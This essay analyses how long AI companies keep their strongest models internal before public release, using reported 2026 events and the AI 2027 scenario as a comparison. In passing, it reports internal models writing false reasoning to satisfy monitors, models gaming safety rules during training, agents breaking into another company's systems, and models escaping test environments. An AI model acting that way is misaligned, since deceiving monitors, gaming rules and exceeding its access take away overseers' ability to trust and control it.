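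Anthropic's behaviour in these months suggests that it wanted to sell the model. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company went from considering all existing safeguards inadequate to a public launch in less than three months. To launch sooner, Anthropic accepted filters that it knew were too strict, so for the time being Opus 4.8 would answer most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. A company using safety as an excuse to keep its model to itself would have had little reason to accept a worse product to launch sooner. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April may have added to the pressure to launch, though.

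The case for the biology filter was also stronger than it would have been in April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes an exercise in which pairs of one biologist and one AI expert had 16 hours to plan a defence for crops against an engineered disease. Two of the three pairs with a generalist biologist beat all three pairs with a specialist. Judges estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The task was beneficial, but the result suggests that the model could replace some of the scarce expertise that limits weapons programmes.

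Anthropic defends Fable 5's filters against distillation and frontier AI research by arguing that copied models might lack safeguards and that helping other developers could speed up a dangerous race. Both arguments are reasonable, but the filters also protect the company's commercial lead.

An export control directive from the US Department of Commerce lengthened the wait too, because it led Anthropic to suspend both models soon after the launch. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable 5 on July 1, about three weeks after the suspension. Anyone who missed the few days before the suspension got a Mythos-class model 127 days after Anthropic's staff did.

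Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November versions, like the earlier ones, as one model with different safeguards. The company's engineers used the model before release for software migrations they could not otherwise have done, but the date they started is not public.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability, and the delay also slowed the company's own work. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a "critical" level, the highest in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework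 required the slowdown, and a White House official said OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily.

OpenAI was already dealing with a security failure in which some of its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a hacking test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research computers. As of August 18, many Astra workloads were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had also extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and it estimated that monitoring took about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

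OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It gave Astra to a limited set of organisations on September 3 and began offering it to Plus subscribers the next day. Notebookcheck found that Plus subscribers could use Astra for long tasks and coding but needed a more expensive plan to use it in ordinary chats.

This episode suggests a way to distinguish the two motives for withholding a model. A company that withholds a model to get ahead of its rivals has a strong reason to keep using it for research. OpenAI instead accepted delays to its own research, which is good evidence that it took the danger seriously. Pausing internal use also limits the capability gap, because the company gains less from the model while customers wait.

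The pause was only partial, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a period of restricted internal use, followed by wider access for staff who used Astra as a coding agent. Sottiaux's description of Astra as a competitive advantage before its general release shows that OpenAI benefited from this early access. That benefit doesn't mean OpenAI's safety reasons for the delay were insincere.

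Anthropic's treatment of Mythos Preview is weaker evidence about its motives. After the 24-hour check, staff used the model widely while the public had no access, which would be expected whether Anthropic was worried about hackers or wanted a head start. The early launch of Fable 5 is better evidence that Anthropic was worried about hackers.

### Limited release as a middle path

A limited release lets a company earn some money from a model and learn how people use it without giving everyone access. It also makes distillation harder, since the company knows who its customers are. For a model with dangerous hacking skills, it can provide the "adaptation buffer" proposed in AI Frontiers.

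Partners had Mythos Preview for about two months before Fable 5 came out, while Astra's first customers had it for only a day before other subscribers began to get it. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the two releases, which were similar mainly in that OpenAI gave Astra's advanced hacking ability first to a small group of testers, with more defenders to get access later.

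Both companies have since restricted particular abilities and sold the rest of the model. Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public in April, but in June it withheld only what the classifiers blocked. By November, organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Restricting only some abilities narrows the gap for most customers, but a security researcher who fails the vetting may see little improvement.

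A limited release shouldn't count as a public one in measurements of the gap. Mythos Preview's partners could use the model to look for flaws in their software, but not to write a new product or run AI experiments. The April release therefore narrowed the gap only at a few organisations and only for that one purpose.

### Have companies sold the smaller model and kept the larger one?

Companies have held back models several times, usually for a few months. The oldest well-known case is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI released a small version at once and larger ones over the following months, because it was worried that people would use the full model to produce misleading text. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls GPT-2 the only model before Mythos that a company had initially kept from the public entirely, but the small version was public from the start.

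| Model held back | What the public could use instead | Length of wait | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-2 (2019) | Smaller versions | Almost 9 months | Misuse |
| Claude 3.5 Opus (reported, 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Never released | Cost, according to SemiAnalysis |
| o3 (2025) | o3-mini | 2.5 months | Safety testing, then a change of product plans |
| Google's olympiad model (2025) | A faster, weaker version | Unknown | Speed |
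| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months | Hacking ability |

Like OpenAI's olympiad model, a version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal level in July 2025, but it took hours to work through the problems. In August, Google gave that version to a small group of mathematicians. Subscribers to its most expensive plan got a faster version that performed at bronze-medal level.

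Mythos Preview is the closest match to the scenario in *AI 2027*. While it was available only to partners, Anthropic publicly released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic later confirmed that neither had advanced the limit of what its models could do, because it already had a more capable one. It therefore sold models weaker than its best for about two months, compared with around six months for the fictional OpenBrain.

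None of the companies said it held a model back to use it for AI research. The closest account came from SemiAnalysis, which described Anthropic using Opus to improve another model but thought the company's main concern was the cost of serving Opus to customers. A company that wanted to save a model for research would be unlikely to say so, so the lack of such statements is only weak evidence that companies didn't do this.

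Cost has more often affected who can use a model and how much they can use it. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic sold it without restriction to developers who paid per use. Subscriptions included it only until June 22, after which Anthropic planned to charge subscribers extra until the company had enough computing power. OpenAI's rules for Astra, which vary by plan, have a similar effect. Both companies released their models despite high demand and limited how much customers could use at a fixed price.

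OpenAI's latest releases don't match the forecasts. On November 17, 2026, it launched GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 per million output tokens and GPT-6.2 Sol at $10 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI rates Astra "High" for its ability to improve AI, while Sol falls below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenBrain would probably have kept Astra and sold only Sol, whereas OpenAI sold both, although it may have had a stronger model that it didn't sell.

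### Has the wait grown?

The known waits start from different events, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Model | Measured from | Measured to | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | First internal use | Public release | About 6 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training | Public release | 2 to 5 or 6 to 9 months |
| o3 | Announcement | Public release | At least 3.8 months |
| Mythos Preview | First internal use | Limited release | 1.4 months |
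| Mythos Preview | First internal use | Release of Fable 5 | 3.5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Test results | First sale to Plus subscribers | At least 1 month |

Only GPT-4 and Mythos Preview allow a fair comparison, and between them the public's wait fell from about 6 months to 3.5. The comparison is still imperfect because the public never got Mythos Preview itself, unlike GPT-4. Fable 5 is a newer model whose own release lag may have been much shorter than 3.5 months.

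Two models from different companies can't establish a trend. The figures for Astra and o3 are minimums, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's range is wide enough to fit either a rise or a fall. These figures show only that holding times for released models have not clearly increased since 2023. This goes against Stix and colleagues' expectation that companies would keep more of their best systems for internal use only, though that expectation also covered models that would never go on sale.

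The capability gap may have grown even though the wait was shorter. METR's central estimate is that progress was twice as fast as usual, which would make the 3.5 months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 equal to about seven months of ordinary progress, compared with six for GPT-4. At METR's low estimate of 1.3 times the usual pace, the gap would be about 4.5 months, and at its high estimate of 3 times, it would be just over 10. The gap would have shrunk only if progress had been less than about 1.7 times as fast as usual.

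### The models missing from the table

The average wait in a table of released models understates how long companies hold their models, because the table leaves out models that have no release date. Claude 3.5 Opus is missing because it never went on sale, and so are the models that AI companies were still holding in December 2026.

Suppose a company released three models after holding them for two, three and four months, and has held a fourth for a year so far. The average holding time for the released models is three months. Including the fourth raises the average to 5.25 months, and it keeps rising until the company releases that model. The median for all four stays at 3.5 months however long the company holds the fourth. But outsiders can calculate the median only if they know how many models the company is holding, and companies don't publish that number.

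The bias is worse for recent models. A model that staff first used in September 2026 could be in the table by early December only if its company released it within about three months. If every company had decided in September to hold each new model for a year, the table would look the same today. Short waits at the end of the table could mean that companies are releasing models faster, or that the slow releases haven't happened yet.

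The time between releases doesn't show how long a company held each model. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, but a company could release a new model every 75 days even if its staff had been using each one for six months beforehand.

Even when all of a model's dates are known, the model may change between them. Anthropic's staff used an early snapshot of Mythos Preview in February, and training continued before partners got the model in April. Anthropic had the exact weights that partners received for less than six weeks before sharing them. The lag from the early snapshot shows how long staff had a useful head start, while the lag from the final weights shows how long Anthropic took to test and launch the finished product.

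AI companies could fill in most of the table. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR dated unreleased models by the day most employees got access to them, so Anthropic keeps these records. If developers published that date in each system card, outsiders could calculate the lag for every model they release, but would still need a count of the models that are never released.

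## Do the unreleased models of late 2026 match the forecasts?

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain decides in January 2027 not to release Agent-2. Anthropic and OpenAI were in a similar position by late November 2026. Insiders said both had models far stronger than the ones they sold, and Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. Unlike in the scenario, the public knows these models exist, and Anthropic has limited its own use of at least one.

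### Proofs from models nobody can buy

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026), the proof took up more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge published it as millions of lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

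Dupré refers to the model only as Claude. In the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) calls it an unreleased "research" version. Mills adds that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. In September, OpenAI announced that a model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Dupré describes that model only as advanced, so it may not have been the one Mills mentions.

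These proofs show that the internal models are very good at mathematics, but not how much better they are than the public ones. To find out, someone would have to give Fable 5.2 the same problem, an equally good mathematician and the same computing power. A proof of 250,000 pages probably took far more computing power than most customers could afford, so part of Alpöge's advantage may have come from the budget rather than the model. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check by computer, and therefore to train for, so a lead there may not extend to AI research.

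### What Axios reported

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to sell. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

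The sources described two technical difficulties. In reinforcement learning, a model that gets around a safety rule can score higher than one that obeys it. Researchers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced internal models sometimes left that reasoning out or wrote a false version that would satisfy the people monitoring them.

Mills could not show how large the gap is. Apart from its examples of earlier proofs and security incidents, the report doesn't name the models the sources feared, and it contains no test scores. "Far more powerful" could mean two months or a year ahead. The report also doesn't give the number of employees who share the fears. Worried people are more likely to talk to a journalist, so two dozen sources are good evidence that the debate is real but poor evidence of what most staff believe. The companies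 have not published the tests in which models proved hard to control, so outsiders can't judge whether those tests resembled ordinary use.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins during training, and that it might hold back even at a cost. In the replies Mills prints, neither company disputes that its internal models are much stronger than its public ones.

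Some people in these debates want the best models to stay inside the companies permanently. Customers would buy products that the models had helped make for business, science or mathematics. *AI 2027* describes nearly the same arrangement in its race ending, where a wider group can buy software and smaller AIs that Agent-5 has designed. Companies that adopted this arrangement could keep much of their revenue while the gap grew without limit.

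### What Anthropic paused

On November 30, Amodei announced several measures at once, and they affect the gap in opposite ways.

| Measure | Reason given | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in general release of new frontier models | Misuse filters are below the standard Anthropic wants | Wider, because the public waits longer |
| Delay of at least six weeks to the next pretraining run | Securing the weights and improving alignment | Narrower, because the next internal model arrives later |
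| Limits on staff use of one frontier model | More testing, monitoring and controls | Narrower, if the limits slowed research |
| 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | A first step towards a speed limit | Slightly narrower |

Some of the news coverage confused the training delay with the pause in releases. The opening of *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a release, but they apply to training. The pause in releases has no end date and lasts until Anthropic has improved its classifiers. In the passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei doesn't say when that pause began or which models it covers. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 on November 9, so in early December its best public model was less than a month old.

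*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic may extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project differ on how much the training delay matters, but they could both be right. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that the project's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The next Claude model might arrive six weeks late, which matters in a close race. But Anthropic's researchers can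 keep improving their methods in the meantime and use them in the delayed run, so the company loses little of its long-term progress.

If Lifland's estimate is correct, the pause in releases will affect the gap much more than the training delay will. If the pause also lasts six weeks and internal progress falls three days behind where it would have been, the public loses 39 days relative to Anthropic's staff. At twice the ordinary pace, those 39 days add about two and a half months of ordinary progress to the gap. The increase would be smaller at first because the staff also have to wait for the next model.

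### Anthropic and OpenAI compared with OpenBrain

The closest moment in *AI 2027* is January 2027, when OpenBrain withholds Agent-2.

| | OpenBrain in January 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of internal models | Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress | Far above public models, according to unnamed sources |
| Use in research | OpenBrain's main use for the model | Extensive, though Anthropic has limited the use of one model |
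| Reason given | Danger, although the company really wants to focus on research | Danger; the real motive is uncertain |
| Companies involved | One, with rivals three to nine months behind | At least two, with little distance between them |
| Government's role | Officials know about the model but leave its release to the company | The American government has blocked releases itself |
| Public knowledge | Almost none | The models exist and have solved famous problems |

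The real models have already done some of what makes Agent-2 dangerous. Johnson writes that over the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies got out of their test environments, and that some hacked real systems while pursuing a goal. He doesn't describe any that then survived undetected, as OpenBrain's safety team fears Agent-2 might. METR's central estimate for Anthropic implies a research progress multiplier of 2 to 2.6, somewhat below Agent-2's 3.

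**Security.** Anthropic is also trying to prevent the theft of model weights, a danger that OpenBrain handles badly. It postponed its training run partly to improve security before there was a new model to steal. The AI Futures Project doubts that the companies' security is as good as OpenBrain's. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the team judges that Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't yet protect themselves against current AI agents, though the weights themselves may be safer.

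In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can withhold Agent-2 because no rival sells anything comparable. Anthropic and OpenAI are so close in capability that either could put pressure on the other by releasing its best model. If both hold back for the same reason, neither faces that pressure, and how far the gap can widen depends on Google, Meta and the developers of open-weight models. *AI 2027* doesn't explore this case.

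In June 2026 the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market, directly widening the gap between internal and public capability. Parekh (2026) writes in a newsletter post, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, that the interruption lasted twenty days and that the government then restricted access to OpenAI's models too. In *AI 2027*, the government takes control of such decisions only after the October leak.

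Outsiders also have better access to internal models than *AI 2027* forecast. METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture have staff inside Anthropic with "employee-like access", and Amodei says a White House accord on superintelligence has recommended similar steps across the industry. In *AI 2027*, outside evaluators get only the weaker Agent-3-mini, a week before its release.

**Public knowledge.** OpenBrain tells the public little about its best models. Anthropic and OpenAI have demonstrated some of theirs by solving famous problems, which brings prestige and probably helps with hiring. But the public hears mostly about mathematics and hardly anything about how well the models do AI research, the ability that matters most in the forecasts.

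Some of what the public hears about unreleased models is rumour. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes talk among industry insiders, just before Amodei's announcement, that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Anthropic hadn't confirmed this, and some experts thought the claims were exaggerated or wrong. People outside the company have no way to check such a story, which is also true in the scenario.

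### How to tell precaution from advantage

A company might withhold a model from customers out of caution or to gain a head start on competitors. For outsiders trying to tell which, the most useful choice to look at is whether the company also restricts the model's use in its own research, since a company seeking a head start would avoid doing so.

A restriction on research use tells outsiders more than its absence does. If the danger is that criminals would use the model for hacking, a cautious company could still let its own vetted staff use it freely. Suppose that 60 percent of cautious companies would restrict research use, and that 10 percent of companies seeking an advantage would do so for the sake of appearances. Starting from even odds, a restriction raises the probability that the company is being cautious to

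0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 86 percent.

Unrestricted research use lowers it only to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9) = 31 percent.

These percentages are only illustrations, but with any similar numbers, there would still be a real chance that a company using its model without restriction was sincere about the danger. A company that withholds a model as dangerous but uses it fully for research is behaving as forecast, and the public falls behind just as quickly whatever the company's motive.

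Staffing also helps show why a company is withholding a model. A company that wanted to release its model would assign people to build defences against misuse, which OpenBrain neglects. The safety explanation looks credible if the company releases the model when its filters pass a test, but it looks like an excuse if the release comes days after a rival catches up, with the same filters as before.

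By these standards, Anthropic's limits on staff use of a frontier model are the best evidence of its caution. Amodei wrote that the company had "delayed full internal deployment" of the model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. Outsiders don't know how long the limits lasted or whether they covered AI research. If they didn't cover AI research, Anthropic could have kept most of its head start.

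The staff transfers are also good evidence. According to Nolan, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The transfers slow the research that a company seeking an advantage would most want to protect, and the work on safeguards should help end the pause in releases.

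The training delay is weaker evidence because it may have set Anthropic back very little. If Lifland's estimate of two to three days is right, a competitive company could accept the delay for the good publicity alone. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, a gain of around $100 billion based on its valuation of about $1.5 trillion at listing. Investors may have liked the caution or inferred that Anthropic had something impressive to be cautious about, but Amodei couldn't have counted on either reaction.

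The same doubt applies to the 14-day wait, which covers only research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer inadequate and supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level. The six waits would total 84 days, during which the company could still use its previous model for research.

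Caution can also bring a competitive advantage. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its responsible practices, and that other companies then copied those practices to compete for staff. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. In the June suspension, for example, Anthropic acted on a government order, so the suspension is no evidence about its motives.

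Too little information is public to apply the test to OpenAI's current unreleased models. In August the company restricted its own use of GPT-6 Astra, which counts in its favour, but its reply to Axios was about releases and didn't cover how staff use the newer models. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, but the proposal wouldn't restrict OpenAI unless the limits took effect.

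Employees at the two companies seem more worried about the opposite danger, that the models will be released too early. Those who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety. *AI 2027* assumes that OpenBrain's leaders care more about research than sales. If these employees understand their executives correctly, the companies still faced commercial pressure to sell their best model in late 2026.

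### How the authors grade their forecast

The AI Futures Project has checked its predictions twice in 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that numerical measures were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most descriptive predictions were on schedule. In August the team put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 percent, depending on the method, and used 75 percent for its own forecasts.

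The method compares how fast something changed in reality with how fast it changes in the scenario. A score of 1 means reality is on pace, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. These are some of the predictions graded in February.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
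| A leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's distance from its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Performance on SWE-bench Verified rose 2.5 points, about a fifth of the predicted 13. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the scores by category, because 7 of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Averaging the individual predictions instead would have given 75 percent in February, changing the result as much as six months of new data did.

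The rise from 65 to 75 percent isn't clear evidence of acceleration either, because the two results cover different items. For the August grading, Lifland and colleagues dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. The worst score in August was for public awareness of AI, which one survey showed had not grown as predicted. In a discussion of the post, one team member suggested that this item should perhaps not count, since public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI improves.

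At 75 percent of the predicted pace, the team's "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027. The team defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival was November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030. Since August, all their forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so voluntary pauses like Anthropic's would delay events without making the forecasts wrong.

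None of the items directly measures the gap between a company's best internal and best public models. The closest is AI's effect on the speed of software research, for which *AI 2027* gives separate public and internal figures. In February the team compared both figures with a single estimate. In August it estimated the public and internal effects separately, which allows a rough comparison for one kind of work. But these are the forecasters' own estimates, not test results. The distance between rivals is only indirect evidence, and it suggests less room for a wide gap than there was in the scenario.

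One reader of the February grading guessed in response that customers were now getting the best coding agents only about a month late. Less than two weeks after the grading appeared, Anthropic gave its staff Mythos Preview, and the public did not get a comparable model until June. Both gradings came too early to include METR's assessment of Anthropic, the Riemann proof or the November pause.

An independent tracker covers 53 of the scenario's predictions. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the tracker listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. Another 13 were only beginning to show signs of coming true, and 9 were not yet testable. That makes 27 of the 53 on schedule or better, or 27 of the 31 with a clear result. The statuses are one person's judgments, and the totals give minor predictions as much weight as central ones.

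The tracker's author noticed that predictions about security and government were coming true sooner than predictions about capabilities. In April 2026, Mythos could find unknown software flaws without human help, an ability the tracker matches to Agent-2 in early 2027. If this pattern continues, companies may have safety reasons to withhold models before the models are good enough at research to produce a gap as wide as OpenBrain's.
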